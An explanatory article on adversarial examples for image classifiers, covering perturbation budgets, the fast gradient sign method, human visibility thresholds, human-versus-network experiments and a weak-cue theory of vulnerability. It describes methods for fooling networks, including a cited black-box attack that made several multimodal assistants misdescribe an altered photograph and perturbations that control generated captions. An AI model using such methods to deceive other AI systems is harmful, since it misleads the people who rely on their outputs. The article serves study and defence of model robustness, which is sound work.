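# Deep networks' sensitivity to differences people cannot see, and what it means for reliability

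## Images as numbers, and what the eye can resolve

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "malignant", to a picture. Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their settings come from training on labelled pictures, not from a programmer's rules. These networks respond to differences between pictures that are too slight for a person to notice. This can be useful, because a network may separate two groups of medical images that look alike to a specialist. It can also be a weakness, because an outsider can change the label by altering a picture in ways people cannot see. Both are possible because much of what a network receives from a picture never reaches the eye.

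### Pixels, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a colour image holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the popular test collection CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. Programs often divide every value by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest step the format can store 1/255, or about 0.004.

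A classifier is a function from that list of numbers to one of a fixed set of labels. A network computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest one. During training, a loss function measures the network's error on labelled examples, and the loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. This procedure does not specify which properties of a picture should affect the label.

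The adjustments depend on the gradient. When a quantity depends on many numbers, its gradient lists the rate at which the quantity rises as each number increases. Together the entries point in the direction of fastest increase. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same kind of calculation gives the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which has 150,528 entries for a 224 by 224 image. Each entry shows whether raising one pixel value would push the network towards or away from the correct answer, and how strongly.

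### Perturbations and the first adversarial examples

A perturbation is a change added to an image's pixel values. Researchers cap it with a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is usually the most that any one value may change. The customary budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses them to compare 186 networks built to resist perturbations. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Another convention caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, commonly at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the perturbation is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, each can change by about 2.3 steps out of 255, but an attacker can also concentrate it in a few pixels.

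An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, by deliberate search within a small budget, so that a network's answer changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the original and altered images can look identical. A visible change can also count, because, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, an example is adversarial if it is designed to cause a mistake. They also state an assumption that most of the field leaves unstated: the label people gave the clean image is still correct, because the change is too small to turn the object into something else.

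The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network return it, while keeping every pixel value in the permitted range. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled all of one set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 1.7 steps out of 255.

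When Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. They found perturbations, averaging 0.058 in size, that brought a small network's accuracy on its training images down to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Some of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including ones trained from scratch on different examples, so the weakness was not just an accident of one network's training.

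That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Suppose three entries of the gradient are 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001, and ε is one step. The method raises the first and third pixel values by one step and lowers the second by one step. It ignores the size of the entries because the budget limits each value separately, so to a first approximation the loss rises most when every value moves by the full amount. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a stronger variant that makes many smaller changes, computes a new gradient after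 each and clips the result to stay inside the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. The network labelled a photograph a panda before the perturbation and a gibbon after it, and this remains the most famous adversarial example. The budget was 0.007 on the network's scale, which they equated with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the change is in fact smaller than 1/255 of the range, so saving the image as a standard 8-bit file would round it away. Such a file can store perturbations of several whole steps.

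With a larger perturbation budget, the same method caused a network on CIFAR-10 to misclassify 87 percent of the altered images. The network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 percent, so errors of this kind can't be detected by looking for low confidence. Such small shifts can have a large effect because a great many of them push the output in the same direction at once.

Current networks are still vulnerable to such changes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, after an attack that needed no access to the models' internals. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. *Dithering Defense* (2026) measured the effect of attacks on DINOv2, a family of networks that convert images into numerical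 summaries for other programs to use. The networks were tested on finding other photographs of the same place. Without an attack, the largest network scored about 89 percent on a standard measure of retrieval quality. Under every attack tried, undefended networks with 21 million, 86 million and 300 million parameters all scored below 1.6 percent, so the larger networks were no safer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions that a model wrote.

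### Measuring accuracy

The word "accuracy" can refer to several different measures. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new data like the training data. Researchers who study attacks call this clean accuracy because nobody has tampered with the images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can occur when a hospital buys a different scanner or a website starts compressing its photographs more heavily. High in-distribution accuracy does not guarantee that a network will perform well after a shift.

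Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within a given budget. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ImageNet networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed images. On 1,000 photographs, their clean accuracy ranged from 71.0 to 79.7 percent, and their robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 ranged from 42.2 to 62.3 percent. These were among the best networks of their type, yet the attack lowered each one's accuracy by between 17 and 29 percentage points. Any robust accuracy is provisional because a better attack may lower it.

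Medical work needs two more measures, because diseases are often rare. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a disease, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 95 percent accurate but misses every diseased scan. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy scans and the accuracy on diseased ones. In this example, those are 100 percent and 0 percent, so balanced accuracy is 50 percent. AUC ("area under the curve") is based on the classifier's scores rather than its final yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

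### What the eye can resolve

A person sees the same picture only after a screen turns the numbers into light, the eye's optics scatter and blur that light, and the retina samples it unevenly. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that a program works directly from the digital file, limited only by the file's resolution. Some perturbations are too small to flip a single bit on an 8-bit display, so they do not change what the screen shows.

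Sharp vision is confined to the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the limits of sharpness in 18 observers by sliding a display towards and away from them to vary the number of pixels in each degree of the visual field. For black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, compared with the 60 implied by the 20/20 standard. Ten degrees away from the centre, the limit was 2.3 times lower for black-and-white patterns and nearly five times lower for coloured ones. At any one moment, people see most of a picture blurred, especially its fine colour detail, but they rarely notice because they keep moving their eyes.

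Still, the fineness of the pixel grid is often not what hides a perturbation. A 224-pixel image shown 14 degrees wide, about the size that Elsayed and colleagues used in their experiments, has only 16 pixels per degree, and an observer who looks straight at a pixel of high enough contrast can pick it out. The more important limit is contrast itself. To measure it, experimenters show striped patterns of varying fineness and strength, as *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* describes, and record the faintest stripes that people can detect. *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search* uses a formula fitted to such data:

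contrast threshold = (1/75) · exp(0.106 · f · (e + 2.3) / 2.3)

Here f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree, and e is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. The threshold is never lower than 1/75, or about 1.3 percent. For stripes at 4 cycles per degree, the threshold is 2 percent at the centre of gaze and 13 percent at ten degrees. The 13 percent figure is rough, because the formula makes vision fall off more steeply away from the centre than Ashraf and colleagues found.

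As a rough estimate, stripes that alternate one step above and one step below mid-grey on a typical screen have a contrast of about 1.7 percent, which is under the 2 percent threshold. Stripes of eight steps up and down have a contrast of about 14 percent, well above it. So of the usual budgets, a change of 1/255 is probably hidden on a plain grey background, but a change of 8/255 may be visible. The texture in photographs can mask a faint pattern, so experiments with viewers are needed to determine whether people notice a particular perturbation.

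Firestone warns against concluding too much even when people plainly cannot see a change. If the eye never passed the change on to the brain, we learn little from their failure to see it about how the brain would have handled the information.

### Three origins of a small difference

Two image files can differ by a few steps in several thousand pixel values without anyone being able to see the difference. The reason they differ matters a great deal, but it cannot be determined from the pixel values alone.

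A difference people cannot see may still correlate with what is being classified. For example, a disease might change the texture of a tissue in every patient, but so slightly that the change falls below a doctor's contrast threshold. A network that detects this change has learned a real property of the tissue, and its answers have a fair chance of staying accurate at another hospital with a different camera.

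The difference may also be related to how the image was recorded. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could recover an image's technical history from the numerical summaries produced by 47 networks. With the best group of networks, the classifier identified which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used more than 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 17 percent. Ramos and colleagues also tried to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, masking 95 percent of each photograph so that its subject would provide little information. With every network trained to match pictures with captions, they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, and with some more than 30 percent, where guessing would give 11 percent. These traces, which are often imperceptible to people,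 raised or lowered accuracy at recognising objects depending on whether they happened to be correlated with the object labels.

Finally, someone may have added the difference for its effect on the network. Such a perturbation reflects neither the subject nor the camera.

Whether to trust a network's sensitivity depends on whether it responds to a real sign of the disease or to an accident of how the images were collected, and the standard measures distinguish these cases poorly. If most of the images of sick patients came from one hospital's scanner, in-distribution accuracy will be high whether the network responds to the disease or to the scanner, because the test images contain traces of both. Testing under a distribution shift, such as on images from other scanners, can reveal that the network relies on the scanner, but only if someone thinks to run that test. Robust accuracy doesn't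 distinguish the cases either, because an attacker can alter any faint pattern the network uses, including one that really does accompany the disease. A successful attack therefore shows that the network depends on something small, but not whether that pattern is a real sign of disease.

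## What "imperceptible" means and how it is tested

Researchers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, but the word covers four claims that need different evidence. A change can be small, staying within a numerical limit such as 8/255. It can be undetectable, so that viewers who look for it do no better than guessing. It can be unreported, meaning people can detect it but do not mention it or change their answers because of it. Or it can be meaningless, meaning people see it clearly and take it for noise.

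### Four claims in one word

People can sometimes see small changes to an image. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to pick out altered photographs of birds. At a budget of 8/255, which many researchers treat as invisible, people succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

If a change is undetectable, viewers see no difference that they could fail to report. One example is the perturbation in the famous panda photograph, which is too small for an ordinary screen to show.

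A change that people don't report can still affect their judgements. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made few errors when classifying a single altered photograph, even at a budget of 16/255. But when other people saw two altered copies of one photograph and had to say which looked more like a cat, they chose the copy designed to raise a network's score for "cat" slightly more often than the other.

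A pattern can be meaningless to people without being small. Networks confidently label some images "robin" or "centipede" even though they look to people like coloured television static. These images are not slightly altered photographs, and people can easily see their coloured dots.

Researchers have confused these claims. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, describe an earlier study of handwritten digits in which the alterations covered as much as 14 percent of an image's pixels. Because people still named the original digit, the researchers concluded that they could not perceive the alterations, but those answers show only that people did not report the change.

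### Why a pixel budget does not measure visibility

A budget of 8/255 limits how far each pixel value may move, but visibility also depends on how the changes are arranged. Within that budget, raising every pixel by eight steps would make a photograph slightly lighter, while alternately raising and lowering neighboring pixels by eight steps would lay a fine texture over it. The photograph itself also affects visibility. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a small perturbation can look larger in a dark region.

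Veerabadran and colleagues found direct evidence that perturbations of the same size can differ in visibility. They mirrored perturbations designed for particular photographs, which kept the size and overall statistics exactly the same. When they added each version to the photographs, people judged that the original perturbations distorted the picture more than the mirror images did.

Redgrave and Czajka tested how detection varies with the budget by recruiting 330 people online. Each person judged 50 images, made up of ten photographs of birds and four altered copies of each, with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. The participants had already seen examples of altered photographs, so they knew what to look for. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the changes at 4/255 and over 80 percent at 8/255. Since four-fifths of the images were altered, someone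 who always answered "altered" would have scored well at every budget. But that strategy can't explain why participants missed the smallest changes, so the rise in detection is probably real.

Networks failed at changes much smaller than those people noticed. Two networks without adversarial training identified which of 200 bird species was in an unaltered photograph about 74 and 77 percent of the time. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, both scored below 0.2 percent. Broad categories were a little harder to disrupt. A standard network sorting images into CIFAR-10's ten categories was still right 39 percent of the time at 1/255, but almost never at 4/255. For photographs like these, the range of budgets in which networks fail and people see no change ends somewhere below 8/255.

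Some attacks have no pixel budget. For example, they recolour a wall or a piece of clothing, on the assumption that people will accept the new colour as natural. For such attacks, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes calling an altered image imperceptible if people rate it, on average, as no more modified than the original images, within a set tolerance. The originals are rated too because real photographs can also look odd, especially older ones with poor lighting and low resolution. In a study with 346 participants, three attacks that change colours and three that use image generators all failed to produce imperceptible images. Many earlier papers on attacks of this type had relied on automated measures of image quality, which predict human judgements poorly, or had not checked image quality at all.

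The result of a visibility test also depends on the task. A recoloured wall may look natural by itself but obviously different beside the original photograph, so a test in which people compare two versions is stricter than one in which they rate single images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of brain responses to altered images, followed the more careful practice of running a pilot test of whether people could tell images apart before describing its chosen perturbation budget as below the threshold for detecting noise.

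### Perturbations that sway people's choices

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that people barely notice might still affect their judgement when they have almost no time to look. They designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a stage to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each of 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers chose a budget of 32/255 because people could notice changes of that size, so the experiment did not test invisible perturbations.

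Any perturbation might cause mistakes by spoiling the picture. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which preserved its size and texture but destroyed its match with the objects in the picture. The inverted perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, and people made fewer mistakes with them than with the upright ones. In another part of the experiment, neither label was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, people chose the label that the perturbation favoured, which would not happen if the perturbation only made the picture worse.

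The perturbations reduced human accuracy only modestly, by less than 10 percent according to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), whereas networks misclassified such images with high confidence. Some of that fall may have occurred simply because the upright perturbation covered parts of the picture that people needed. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at the same perturbation budget, the error rate was 13.5 percent with the upright perturbation and 8.9 percent with the inverted one.

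For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. They removed the time limit, leaving two altered copies of the same photograph on the screen until the person chose one. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. In the most informative version, for example, one copy of an omelette photograph was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking whichever copy looked more distorted.

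At the smallest budget, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A network that had played no part in designing the perturbations chose that copy 85.3 percent of the time. The two-point difference between people and guessing is too small to detect in one person's behaviour, but it is unlikely to be luck across hundreds of participants. The effect grew with the budget.

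This is good evidence that people can be sensitive to a change without reporting it, but weaker evidence that they respond to a change of two steps in a photograph seen by itself. Each copy could differ from the original by two steps in either direction, so the copies could differ from each other by up to four, and people could compare them for as long as they liked. The question was also odd, since an omelette does not much resemble a cat or a truck.

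People seem to respond partly to the perturbation's visible structure. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local patches, with those from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Participants preferred the copies made with the self-attention network as examples of the target category. Those perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edges weakly predicted which copy people chose.

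Adversarially trained networks can produce perturbations with a far larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs, then showed each result for 200 milliseconds to people who had to choose among nine categories, including dog, bird and crab. With the largest perturbations, about 90 percent of people's answers did not match the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. Showing the images for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Equally large perturbations designed with an ordinary network had very little effect.

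Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, but the number needs translating. They capped the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 30, for images with 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps out of 255. That is more than twice the customary limit of 8/255, at which most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study could already see that something was wrong. The perturbations are small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but they are unlikely to be invisible.

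The experiment also casts doubt on the common assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled people, because viewers with enough time still gave the original label. But if people continue to see a crab in Gaziv and colleagues' altered photograph of a dog, it is hard to say they are wrong. The perturbation may have added enough of a crab's visible features to make "crab" a reasonable answer.

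### Guessing the machine's label

Much of the disagreement about human and machine vision concerns patterns that people can see but that appear meaningless to them. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could guess the label a network had given such images. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to identify the label. The images included abstract patterns that AlexNet labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", television static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one that had 400.

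Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could decipher the images, mainly because most participants agreed with the network more often than guessing would predict. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Images and choices | People who agreed more often than chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
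|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static: eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
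| Photographs with a patch of noise: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap is widest in the experiments with 48 labels and 48 images. Someone guessing at random would match the network about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45 percent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing under this rule. None of the 335 people in the two experiments agreed with the network on half the images or more.

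Still, 10 percent is about five times what guessing would produce. Dujmović and colleagues found that a minority of the images accounted for much of the agreement. The one labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or shape that suited the network's label but also suited several other labels. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, people chose from four labels for each of ten patterns, and one of the four was the network's. When the researchers drew the other three at random, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. When they picked alternatives that also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano",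 and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape. The network had chosen "volcano" from 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which images were used. For each category, Dujmović and colleagues picked the pattern people found most like the category and the one they found least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar. With newly made images resembling TV static, agreement was at chance overall and not above chance for any single image.

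Zhou and Firestone reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud resembles a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A network cannot make that distinction because it has to return a label from its list. This explains why a network might label an orange curve "volcano" when people would call it an orange curve, but not why it so strongly prefers "volcano" to "table lamp" when people find the two about equally suitable. However, Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by their own judgement to make the task hard, so the 28.5 percent figure is no more neutral than the 74 percent that Zhou and Firestone obtained with random alternatives.

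Zhou and Firestone also conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the network's label if the noise is visible, the attack works reliably across different networks, and the attacked network matches human accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People did well at picking the networks' label when the alternatives were random, but fell below chance when the alternatives also suited the picture. Some of the networks were old and less accurate than people, so this does not refute the conjecture outright. But it shows that an image's label can be unclear to people even when networks widely agree on it.

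### What a fair comparison leaves unexplained

People and networks may behave differently because their underlying abilities differ, or because something keeps one of them from using an ability it has. Firestone calls the first a difference in competence and the second a difference in performance. For example, someone who can't read a letter chart in a dark room may still know the alphabet. Firestone therefore argues for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put people and machines under similar limits before drawing conclusions about their competence.

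The argument works well for the smallest perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda photograph, even when choosing between only two options. Because people's eyes don't register the perturbation, their failure to see a gibbon doesn't show that they and networks have different concepts of one. The same caution applies to perturbations of size 1/255, which Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed.

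Sharper vision explains networks' errors less well when people can see the alteration. Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons for thinking it is not the main explanation. The first is that the same procedure can produce some patterns that people interpret as the network does and others that they do not, and it seems unlikely that networks use invisible details only in the second group. This argument rests on plausibility, and settling it would require blurring the images and retesting the networks. The second, stronger reason is that networks can also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people see easily. Redgrave and Czajka's finding that people usually notice a perturbation of 8/255 also supports this view, because Veerabadran and colleagues found that people rarely misclassify pictures even at twice that limit.

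A fair test should also give people a list of labels, because networks have one. But if people have to choose a label, someone who sees nothing in an image will still pick the network's answer some of the time, which can look like recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten category labels to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

Reznik and colleagues tested people and networks under more equal conditions. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures with visible, object-like forms, and searched for ones on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. One network might label a picture "golden retriever" while the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. So poor eyesight, short exposure and unfamiliar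 labels could explain little of any disagreement.

The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, and did no better on answers that people marked as certain. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. This comparison makes the networks look worse than they are, because whenever two networks choose opposite labels, a person must agree with one and disagree with the other, so the average across the four had to be about 50 percent. The more important result is that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network that shared people's judgements could have agreed with them about 86 percent of the time, even on pictures made to set it against another network.

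A better measure of the remaining gap comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time, 14 percentage points below the 81.3 percent agreement between two people. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The pictures were selected because networks disagreed about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller. We also don't know whether each person has blind spots of their own, because researchers can't search for a picture that fools one particular brain as they can for a network.

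Even so, limits on eyesight, time and labels do not account for these 14 points. Adversarial training holds a network's answers steady only for pictures very close to its training photographs, and does not teach it where to draw the boundary between categories such as dog and racing car in pictures further away. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest why people may draw such boundaries differently: they learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, they use their sight for much more than naming objects, and their brains have extensive feedback connections that common networks lack. Some of these are differences in what people and networks have learned, which a species-fair comparison is meant to reveal.

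## How many weak cues add up

A cue that points to the right label 52 percent of the time is almost useless by itself, but a classifier that combines three thousand such cues can be right about 99 percent of the time if the cues err independently. An attacker can make the same classifier fail by shifting every cue slightly toward the wrong label, because these small changes also add up.

### Directed and random changes

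The easiest classifier to analyse is a linear one. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two labels according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of classifier to explain why tiny perturbations work. The gradient of the total is simply the list of weights, so an attacker with a budget of ε raises the total most by moving each of the n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The total then rises by

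ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel value is the same however large the image is, but the combined effect grows with the number of values.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker raises or lowers each value by coin toss, and the weights are all about the same size, the total typically moves by only ε · m · √n. The directed change moves it about √n times as far, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 388 times for an ImageNet image with 150,528. This is why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations did so much more damage than random noise.

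Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its full range. These changes are large, but people can still read the digits because each pixel in these images is essentially ink or blank paper. Viewed as an image, the perturbation has no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

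Random noise is also a poor way to prepare a network for an attack. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4 percent of digits altered by an attack. Adding random noise of the same size during training lowered the error rate only to 86.2 percent, while training on digits altered by the attack lowered it to 17.9 percent. Random noise almost never points in the worst direction, so the network learns little about that direction from it.

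The effect grows more slowly with image size than Goodfellow and colleagues' formula suggests. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that engineers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, to keep its totals from growing. A typical weight is proportional to 1/√n, so the effect of a directed change grows in proportion to √n, and the effect of a random change does not grow. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a directed change should have seven times the effect, rather than 49 times. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for many kinds of untrained network. In their experiments it persisted after training, but it weakened when they penalised networks for reacting steeply to pixel changes.

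In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions to test the effect of image size. The higher the resolution, the less distortion an attacker needed to fool a network, even one designed to resist attacks. They leave the cause open. Some theories attribute the effect to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, but those theories assume that the images in each category spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. The researchers found that real categories occupy a rapidly shrinking share of that space as resolution rises.

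Deep networks are not linear, although many consist of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along straight lines starting from an image, and found that a line in the attack's direction crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. It concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. The result does rule out an image and its altered copy lying on a single linear piece, but small changes can still add up across many pieces if the slope stays broadly similar. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the size of a network's gradient closely tracked its vulnerability. The linear calculation is therefore best treated as a useful approximation.

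It also implies that a classifier should be harder to attack if the sum of its absolute weights is smaller. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested this by first summarising images with a method that sets many weights to zero. With these summaries, linear classifiers could provably withstand larger perturbations, and a small non-linear network lost accuracy more gradually under attack.

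### One strong cue and 3,072 weak ones

The linear argument explains why a sum of many cues is easy to move, but not why a classifier would use so many faint cues in the first place. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, addressed this with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of cue:

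- One strong cue equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak cues follows a bell curve with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1, and the weak cues err independently.

Take p = 0.90, d = 3,072 and η = 0.05. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 90 percent of the time. One that uses the sign of a single weak cue is right 52 percent of the time, because the two bell curves overlap almost completely. Averaging the weak cues keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d, or about 0.018. The accuracy of the average is

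Φ(η√d) = Φ(2.77) ≈ 99.7%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Now let an attacker move every weak cue by 2η, or 0.1, against the label. Each mean changes from 0.05 in the right direction to 0.05 in the wrong one, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.3 percent. Random shifts of the same size make almost no difference:

| Weak cues averaged | Accuracy | After random shifts of 0.1 | After shifts of 0.1 against the label |
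|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 657 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 10.0% |
| 3,072 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

It takes 657 weak cues to match the strong one. Accuracy after the directed attack is always 100 percent minus the original accuracy, so every cue that helps on ordinary images does equal harm under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a similar model and stresses that weak cues are useful and may be what makes a classifier excellent. They do harm only when someone can change the image.

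Suppose the weak cues are pixels and one standard deviation is 10 grey levels out of 255. Each pixel is then on average one level lighter in one category than in the other, and the attack moves each pixel by one level. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed changes of that size. Moving only half of the pixels by one level would make classifying by the average of the weak cues no better than guessing.

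Larger images allow classifiers to use even fainter cues. With 150,528 weak cues, the average reaches the same 99.7 percent accuracy when η is only about 0.007. Reversing the average then takes a mean change of about one-seventh of a grey level per pixel, which an attacker could make by changing one pixel in seven by a full level.

Adding the strong cue to the weak ones does not solve the problem. A rule that weights all the cues optimally is 99.8 percent accurate on ordinary images, but it relies mainly on the weak cues because together they are better evidence than the strong one. The same attack therefore cuts its accuracy to about 0.8 percent. A rule that uses only the strong cue stays at 90 percent, because a shift of 0.1 can't turn +1 into −1.

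Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer rule can escape this conflict. If a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.90, the multiplier is 9. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary images can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 9 percent, and one with 95 percent accuracy can have at most 45 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the limit is also 90 percent, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong cue.

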